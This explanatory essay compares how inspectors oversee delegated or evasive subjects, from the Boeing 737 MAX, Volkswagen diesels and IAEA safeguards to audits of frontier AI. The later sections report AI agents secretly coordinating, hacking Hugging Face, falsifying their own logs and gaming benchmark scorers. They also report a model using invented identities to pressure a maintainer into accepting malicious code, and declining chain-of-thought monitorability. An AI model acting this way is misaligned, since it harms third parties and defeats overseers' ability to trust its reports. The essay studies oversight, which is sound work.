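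MCAS activated more than 20 times before Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. It also activated before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off in March 2019, killing 157.

The House committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. They show that Boeing employees had noticed the main weaknesses years earlier:

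- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.
- In 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They feared that calling it a new function would bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the authorised representatives agreed to the plan.
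- In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation.
- In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, though the committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

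Four representatives knew about the simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. It also found that the representative who raised concerns in 2016 did not pass them on. The committee acknowledged that not all of these omissions broke a rule; Boeing, for example, had no legal duty to share the simulator result.

According to Courthouse News, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA staff who took part in flight tests knew about the software redesign, but the certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training, who needed to know, said they did not. *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (AIN, 2020) reported that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the changes.

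A similar gap occurred at the airline. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, MCAS had activated because of the same faulty sensor, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser that MCAS was moving. The captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log but not this remedy, so the next crew could not learn of it from the log.

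### What the investigators concluded

Investigators agreed on most of the facts but differed on how much to blame delegation. The House committee's Democratic staff concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight, and that Boeing's representatives could not act independently of the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The staff also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts.

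In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but it faulted the process itself. The FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in old aircraft models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The office also concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give its staff enough independence. In a statement carried by AJOT, the senior Republicans on the House committee had already stressed that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed review.

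These accounts are compatible. If FAA engineers had kept every task related to MCAS but received the same incomplete description of it, they might well have approved it too. Keeping those tasks would not have helped unless they had also asked or tested what happened when the sensor failed.

The FAA's checks on Boeing's unit were a weak substitute. In 2015, the inspector general reported that the FAA's findings about such units often concerned paperwork errors rather than safety. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features. They objected to a plan that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%.

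The penalties were small too. In 2015 Boeing settled a series of enforcement cases for $12 million and agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. The House committee cites a 2019 *Washington Post* report that Boeing had failed to meet some of its obligations and the FAA had not collected any of the additional money. In the inspection game, even frequent checks do not deter violations if the inspector does not impose the fine.

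### The case for delegation

None of these investigations showed that the FAA could certify a modern airliner alone. In 2019 its acting administrator, Dan Elwell, told the Senate that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, argues that the FAA cannot reproduce Boeing's technical organisation. It reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. The ratio matters more than the exact figures, and pay and career prospects would make it hard for any regulator to close a gap of that size. Other countries' regulators delegate for the same reason.

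Defenders can also point out that American airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018, while manufacturers were doing most of the certification work. This is strong evidence that the whole system of certification, pilots, mechanics and air traffic control was safe, but much weaker evidence that a new design is safe, because most of those flights were on aircraft whose faults had had years to appear. The House committee thought the good record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

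A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation also supported continued delegation in its January 2020 report. The FAA published a plan in response that May, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

A regulator without the manufacturer's expertise has to delegate most of the work, but a small staff could still repeat a few important tests. With far fewer engineers than Boeing, the FAA could have put several ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, triggered MCAS without warning and timed their responses. It would have had to run the test itself, though. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, even during the closely watched recertification of the MAX after the crashes.

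### The 2020 reform and Boeing's authority in 2026

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. It restricts the FAA's delegation of critical design features until the agency has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The FAA must also approve the members of a manufacturer's unit and assign its own safety advisers to them. Managers who interfere with the unit's work can face penalties.

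The disclosure rule addresses the clearest failure in the MAX case, which was that people at Boeing knew important facts and had no duty to report them. It still relies on the company to recognise that a fact is important. Whistleblowers can also report such facts, and the Senate Commerce Committee later published the accounts of seven people from the FAA and the industry who had contacted the committee.

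The reform did not make the representatives independent of Boeing. An expert panel created by the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as still open. One is that the FAA update its rule on changed products to cover new technology, a gap in the rule that had allowed MCAS to be certified.

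The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. These certificates confirm that an individual finished plane matches the approved design and is safe to operate. View from the Wing reports that officials tried to restore Boeing's authority to issue them in 2023, but that the inspector general later found they had no objective criteria for doing so. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Investigators found that workers had removed the panel in the factory and put it back without four bolts, and Boeing could not produce a record of the work.

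The inspector general then audited the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories. Senator Tammy Duckworth's office said in *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures* that the audit showed weaknesses that limited the agency's ability to find and resolve production problems.

In September 2025 the FAA began something close to an experiment, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) announced that the two had produced "comparable production quality findings", and on 20 July 2026 it returned the authority to Boeing for all MAX and 787 planes. Scripps News' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes after years of* (2026) presented the decision as the result of years of safety efforts. The FAA says it will continue to inspect and audit production, and that its inspectors can now spend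 more time on earlier stages of manufacturing, where they can catch problems sooner.

Comparing the two sets of findings is better than trusting Boeing, and it would probably have revealed representatives who passed obviously bad planes. But if each week's planes contained 100 defects and each group noticed 17, their findings would match while 83 defects got through every week. Alternating weeks are also easy to predict, like the schedule of the American air monitors that run every sixth day, so a factory could take more care in the FAA's weeks. The FAA did not say in its announcement whether inspectors planted defects or rechecked the same planes, which would have helped to rule out both possibilities.

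Final inspection checks that a plane matches its approved design. It would not have prevented the MCAS crashes, because MCAS was part of that design. The authority that Boeing regained in 2026 covers only this inspection. Boeing's unit had kept other delegated functions throughout, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed the unit's authorisation for three years.

### Diesel cars that passed in the laboratory

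The FAA relied on Boeing to tell it about MCAS. American environmental regulators had their own emissions test, but they used it under conditions that the manufacturer could recognise. To certify a car, the manufacturer ran it on rollers in a laboratory, following a published driving pattern while equipment measured the exhaust. A standard procedure makes results repeatable and comparable between models, but it also lets the manufacturer know in advance exactly what the test will be.

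The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars turned on the full pollution controls only during emissions tests. In normal driving, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

Regulators required manufacturers to test cars that customers were already driving, and the EPA tested a few dozen more each year, choosing some at random. Neither programme revealed a problem. Testing more cars in the same way would not have helped, because the test could not detect this fault.

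The evidence came from outside the regulatory system. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hoped to show European regulators that diesels built for the stricter American market were clean. It commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three European diesels: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, in Scientific American, reports that the researchers got puzzling results when they compared the cars' emissions on the road and in a laboratory.

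The researchers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them in cities, on motorways and in the hills. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests at the California Air Resources Board (CARB). The BMW generally stayed within the limit on the road, which made it hard to blame the equipment or to argue that no diesel could comply in real traffic.

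Three cars are too few to estimate what share of all diesels broke the limit. Measuring the same car in both settings was still enough to show that something was wrong, but not why. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. CARB then tested updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road.

The regulators also had leverage because Volkswagen could not sell its next year's models without their approval, which they made clear they would withhold until the company explained the results. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* records that Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, which was sixteen months after the university published its study. In the same month as the admission, the EPA told manufacturers that it might add tests to look for such software,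 and officials declined to say what the tests would be.

### How European testing changed

Europe had even better warning, because the European Commission's own research centre had published road measurements in 2011 showing that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than in the laboratory. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that neither the Commission nor national authorities had followed this up by searching for illegal software. Many people assumed that the old laboratory test was too gentle. They were right, but this made it easy to overlook illegal software as another explanation.

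The Commission was already preparing a road test when the scandal broke. From September 2017, new car models in the European Union had to pass a Real Driving Emissions test and a more demanding laboratory test, and by September 2019 the requirement covered nearly all new cars. In the road test, portable equipment measures a car's emissions while it drives for 90 to 120 minutes on urban, rural and motorway roads. Traffic, weather and the driver make every trip different, so it is harder for software to distinguish the test from an ordinary journey.

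That variation also makes the result less exact. A laboratory can control temperature and speed, but on the road the same car might produce different figures on two days. The EU at first let new diesels emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80, and later reduced this to about 1.4 times. Part of the allowance covered measurement error, and part gave manufacturers time to adapt. The road test also covers only a limited range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so a car could still behave differently outside that range.

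Since September 2020, national authorities in the EU have also had to test a minimum number of cars already on the market. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Before then, a manufacturer could choose which country's authority approved its cars, and the others had to accept the approval, so a strict authority risked losing business to a more lenient one.

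### How nuclear inspectors keep count

Nuclear inspectors assume from the start that the country they are inspecting might cheat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not turning civilian uranium or plutonium into bombs. These checks are called safeguards, and they begin with accounts. A country declares how much material each site holds and reports every delivery and shipment. Inspectors compare the books with what is there:

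material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. Some of it may be stuck in pipes, and some may be measurement error. If errors of half a kilogram are typical for this plant, a difference of 0.8 kg is no reason for alarm.

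Accounting becomes less useful as the amount of material grows. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a 1% uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten times that amount. Inspectors there cannot rely on the books alone, even if the operator keeps them honestly, so they measure the material more often and watch it between measurements.

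Where material comes in separate items, such as fuel rods or sealed containers, inspectors verify a random selection using the sampling formula for finite stores. They weigh items, measure their radiation and send some samples to the IAEA's laboratory in Austria. They then put seals on containers and doors so they can tell later whether anyone has opened them. As long as a seal is intact, an inspector does not need to measure the contents again, although the seal does not prevent theft.

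Cameras cover places where people have to move material, and unattended radiation detectors record when fuel passes a set point. The IAEA designs these instruments to reveal tampering and protects the data with digital signatures. The operator supplies the electricity and the building but cannot edit the record without detection. Inspectors compare the different records. If a detector registers a fuel movement that does not appear in the books, or a camera stops just before a seal breaks, they ask for an explanation.

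Inspectors also visit at random times and on short notice, so an operator cannot be sure of having months between visits. At centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium for reactor fuel but could also enrich it for weapons, agreed procedures let inspectors into the machine halls within about two hours of asking. A longer delay would give the operator time to change how the machines are connected.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

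These methods can give good evidence about material that a country has declared. Before 1991, Iraq declared research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors visited about twice a year, counted the fuel and correctly found none missing. Their count was still correct in November 1990, while Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site.

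The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection if it suspected undeclared activity, but it had never used that power to look for a secret site, and it had little information that could raise such a suspicion. Iraq had also begun a crash effort in 1990 to extract weapons material from the declared fuel. It hoped to finish within months, so the schedule of two visits a year was another serious weakness.

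After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They used tips from foreign governments and defectors, took environmental samples and seized documents. In June 1991, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, a team photographed lorries leaving the back of a site with large pieces of enrichment equipment that no improvement in fuel counting would have found.

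The IAEA first made more use of the powers it already had. It began to wipe surfaces with cloths and analyse the dust, since particles too small to see can reveal what a plant has processed. In 1992 such samples helped to show that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can sign to give inspectors much wider access. Countries that sign must declare uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit to check for undeclared activity, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site.

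The IAEA also changed what it concludes. For a country without an Additional Protocol, it normally reports only that declared material remains in peaceful use. For a country with one, it may conclude that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use, but only after it has looked for signs of undeclared material and found none. The weaker conclusion would have been true of Iraq in 1990. Readers who took it to mean that Iraq had no weapons programme were assuming something the inspectors had not checked.

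### Iran and the loss of continuity

Seals and cameras let inspectors rely on a past measurement without repeating it. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If inspectors measured the contents of 50 containers in January and the seals are still intact in June, they still know what the containers hold. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they can no longer assume that the January measurement is still accurate.

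In Iran, the IAEA lost this knowledge in stages. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed IAEA cameras in 2022. The agency could still measure Iran's declared uranium, but it lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Israel and the United States then attacked nuclear sites, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation.

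In the months that followed, Iran let inspectors into some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran, but not into the sites damaged in the attacks, as Castanet reported in *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The IAEA also asked for a special report on the location and condition of Iran's enriched uranium, but by mid-2026 Iran had still given it no account of the material. The agency describes verification of the stockpile as "long overdue" by its own standards, according to Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*.

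A second war began in late February 2026. On 13 November, the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from the roughly 90% that weapons use. It also did not know the location of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Inspectors had visited Bushehr in September but no other site, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026), and that month the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council.

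The figure of 440.9 kg is an estimate of the stock on 13 June 2025, not a current inventory (Libnanews, *Iran*, 2026). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile remained near Isfahan, which may be correct but is not a measurement (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*).

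The IAEA concluded that it could not say "that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material". This is not a finding that Iran has diverted any, and Iran says its programme is peaceful. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the attacks began.

If inspectors return, they can count what they find, but they cannot recover the missing record. Grossi had said that the 440.9 kg stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs, or about 44 kg for each. Suppose inspectors found 400 kg. The other 40.9 kg, nearly enough for one bomb, might be under rubble or at a secret site, and the count alone would not show which. To find out, inspectors would have to dig, take samples and examine Iranian records, and they still might not account for all of it.

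Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and The Business Times notes that military action twice followed IAEA findings. Whether or not the accusation is true, an auditee that expects its answers to be used against it has a reason to withhold them. Grossi told Iran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information, and proposed that monitoring resume in small steps.

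### What did the inspectors still measure themselves?

In all four episodes, counting Iraq and Iran separately, the inspectors kept the legal authority to reach a conclusion, but they differed in how much they could measure without the auditee's help.

| Case | What the inspectors measured themselves | What they did not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Some flight tests | How airline pilots would respond when MCAS acted on a faulty sensor |
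| Volkswagen diesels | Exhaust from a few dozen models or vehicles a year in a laboratory | Exhaust in ordinary driving |
| Iraq before 1991 | Declared nuclear fuel | Activity in undeclared buildings |
| Iran since June 2025 | Material at a few undamaged sites | The enriched uranium at the damaged sites |

The MAX case is the closest match for an AI regulator that delegates testing to a developer. The developer's staff know far more about the system than the regulator does, and requiring them to disclose what they find will help only if they recognise its importance and feel free to report it. The regulator could let them run most of the tests but run a few important ones itself, without telling the developer which. It would also need to make sure its own specialists share what they learn. At the FAA, some staff knew about the change to MCAS while others approved documents without knowing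 about it.

The Volkswagen case supports measuring an AI system in ordinary use, but the emissions researchers only had to use a familiar instrument on the road. An AI inspector who examines records of ordinary use instead of test results still has to decide which of the model's answers are bad.

Nuclear safeguards are the best guide to keeping track of a system between inspections. A developer could give an inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights do. Like a seal on a container, it would show whether the model in use was the one the inspector had examined. It would not show whether that model was safe, or whether the developer had others it had not declared. To look for undeclared models, the inspector would need something closer to the Additional Protocol, such as access to records of computing time and electricity use across the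 whole company.

Continuity would also matter for the laboratory's 10,000 pieces of research. If its logging system failed for two weeks, the inspector could still rerun the experiments that the agents reported from that period, but would have no log showing how many attempts the agents made before reporting each one.

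## Records of audits carried out on frontier AI systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the break-in at the time. OpenAI later let three outside investigators examine its records, and they published an account of the attack and the limits of their inquiry.

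The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Judging by the reasoning they wrote down, most were looking for clues about how ExploitGym scored its tasks, so that they could pass without solving them.

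### What the investigators received

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from the last week of that period.

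About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The auditors could not question the internal model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data. By the end they had 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

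Wijk and colleagues at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much these covered, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the agent for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then ran a similar test on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

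The investigators wrote in their draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and collected 1,196 transcripts. This time, the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the collection. They concluded that these agents wrote well over 95% of the messages, which is about as strong a conclusion as a sample of that size allows, since one failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4.7%. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity. The test could not detect agents that communicated elsewhere, and the investigators know that some did.

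Wijk and colleagues discovered only on their third visit, from the extra transcripts, that agents had falsified parts of their own records. They found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out more skilful falsification, which would be harder to see.

### What people read and what AI read

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each were only one million tokens long, one person would need about 65,000 hours to read the collection, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would read less than 0.3% of it.

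The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They had it search every transcript for each of 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages, and rate what it found from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote reports. The investigators themselves read many messages and excerpts from many transcripts, but AI had usually chosen the excerpts. They do not say how much they read in total.

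Reading time was still short because the AI produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues had no time to read and use much of what it wrote about agents' joint projects, team structures or attempts to evade security checks.

The investigators also found mistakes in the AI's work. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, and the later search that found them still missed cases the investigators knew about. An agent in the attack had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, but the AI that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of the AI to review the summary, it suggested that the summary might make the behaviour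 sound too worrying, since other agents had approved it.

Both copies may have been biased in the same direction for the same reason. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the auditor was the same model as some of the agents it audited. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they say they cannot be confident they would have noticed any. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether the investigators could also have used Claude or an open-weight model. Checking even a few hundred transcripts with a model from another family would have given some idea of how much the first was missing.

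The investigators' work was more reliable where they could check it against known answers, which they could do for the times of actions but not for agents' intentions. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so an AI system estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked at a clock. To test the estimates, Wijk and colleagues hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and compared each with the system's estimate. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

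### What they could not conclude

OpenAI's terms barred the investigators from asking some of the most important questions: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also did not examine the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

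Some of the findings depend on definitions. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of cheating. Other findings depend less on wording. The AI searched for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing. Some commenters on LessWrong argued that an inquiry on such terms should not be called independent.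 Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to see more data.

The repeat visits greatly improved the evidence about what happened on the message board, but OpenAI still decided which events anyone could investigate. OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, is broader, and the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate its key findings. The METR and Redwood investigators did not see that account before publication and did not check its claims.

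### Three scores for one model

METR routinely measures what new models can do. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR estimates this by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

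When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR chose to score such attempts.

| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
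| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, cheats on ten and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluator excludes those ten tasks. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon under the first method but within it under the other two.

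Each of the three methods has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure treats a model that took a shortcut as if it could not have solved the task honestly. It also relies on the evaluator to catch the cheating, since every undetected case counts as a success. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets past the scorer. Excluding it can make a model look more capable than it is, because the model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest, which leaves the easier ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, exclusion also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

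METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The judgement may well be right, but it depended on evidence from the company METR was auditing because METR's own test was inconclusive. METR did not have this problem with the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon it estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

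OpenAI had a legal right to review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When the answer key is wrong

A benchmark replaces an inspector's judgement with an answer key, so its scores are only as reliable as the key. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the benchmark's target programs cannot be attacked through the specified weakness. These programs were included unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a weakness can be exploited.

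Such a benchmark gives higher scores to models that cheat. Suppose 35 of 100 tasks are impossible, and an honest model solves 80% of the rest, for a score of 52. An equally skilled model that also passes 20 of the impossible tasks by cheating scores 72. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were close to doing this. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without carrying out the attack. They did not use this method because they expected a second check, in which a model would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not set up that check. The scorer would have accepted the flags, and anyone who looked only at the scores would have counted attacks that never took place.

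Impossible tasks also make misbehaviour more likely, since an agent that cannot succeed honestly has more reason to cheat. Some commenters on LessWrong want developers to stop using ExploitGym for this reason. An auditor could still deliberately use a few tasks known to be impossible, in a secure environment. They would work like planted faults, because a model could pass one only if it cheated or the answer key was wrong.

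An answer key can also fail because the model was trained on it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another hacking benchmark. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that test material had entered the model's training data. It built a replacement from 20 serious software flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer tasks reduce the risk of contamination, but 20 tasks give only an imprecise estimate. A model that solved 16 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from 56% to 94%.

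### 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before and after release. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skill. It ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. The models had access to the open internet, and the developers' safety filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations.

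In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American, AISI called this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person by an agent that nobody had specifically told to deceive.

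There are too few runs to estimate the frequency of these actions precisely. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. That is 21% of its runs, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs between them. If they had about nine runs each, any one of them could have a true rate as high as 28% and still plausibly show no such actions.

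Even these intervals are too narrow, because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used. The set-up was also unusual, because in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it look as if the task had no permitted solution. However, agents also went beyond the test in some runs where they had everything they needed.

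One documented case is enough to show that a model can behave this way. AISI's evidence for this is strong because the actions left publicly visible traces on a website. The evidence is weaker on what the model understood. AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in his post *Incident Report*, states that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

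AISI found the problem almost by accident. The actions began on 25 July, and on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the runs within an hour. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. AISI had no real-time monitoring for this kind of behaviour during the evaluation and is now adding it. It is also reviewing past evaluations, which may contain similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

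### Reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI and other developers already use monitors that read what their agents write during a task. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second AI system reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of misconduct. This form of instrumentation is appealing because a plan may appear in the reasoning before the model acts on it. One agent in the Hugging Face incident wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A monitor could have flagged this line long before anyone attacked a server.

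Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. A developer could accidentally destroy this by penalising a model in training for writing about cheating, because the model may stop writing about it and still cheat. OpenAI therefore avoids training models against their chains of thought, and METR praised this decision in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers had signed a 2025 paper describing such monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

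OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models" in GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output. Forkast reports that monitors which saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra's written reasoning seems to reveal less. Monitoring actions can still catch an attack, but an inspector may learn of it later and know less about why it happened.

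OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, and says the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to try. Such tests show what Astra can do, but not whether it would do so without being asked. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides secret reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. This is somewhat reassuring, but if a model did this well, its transcripts might show little evidence of it.

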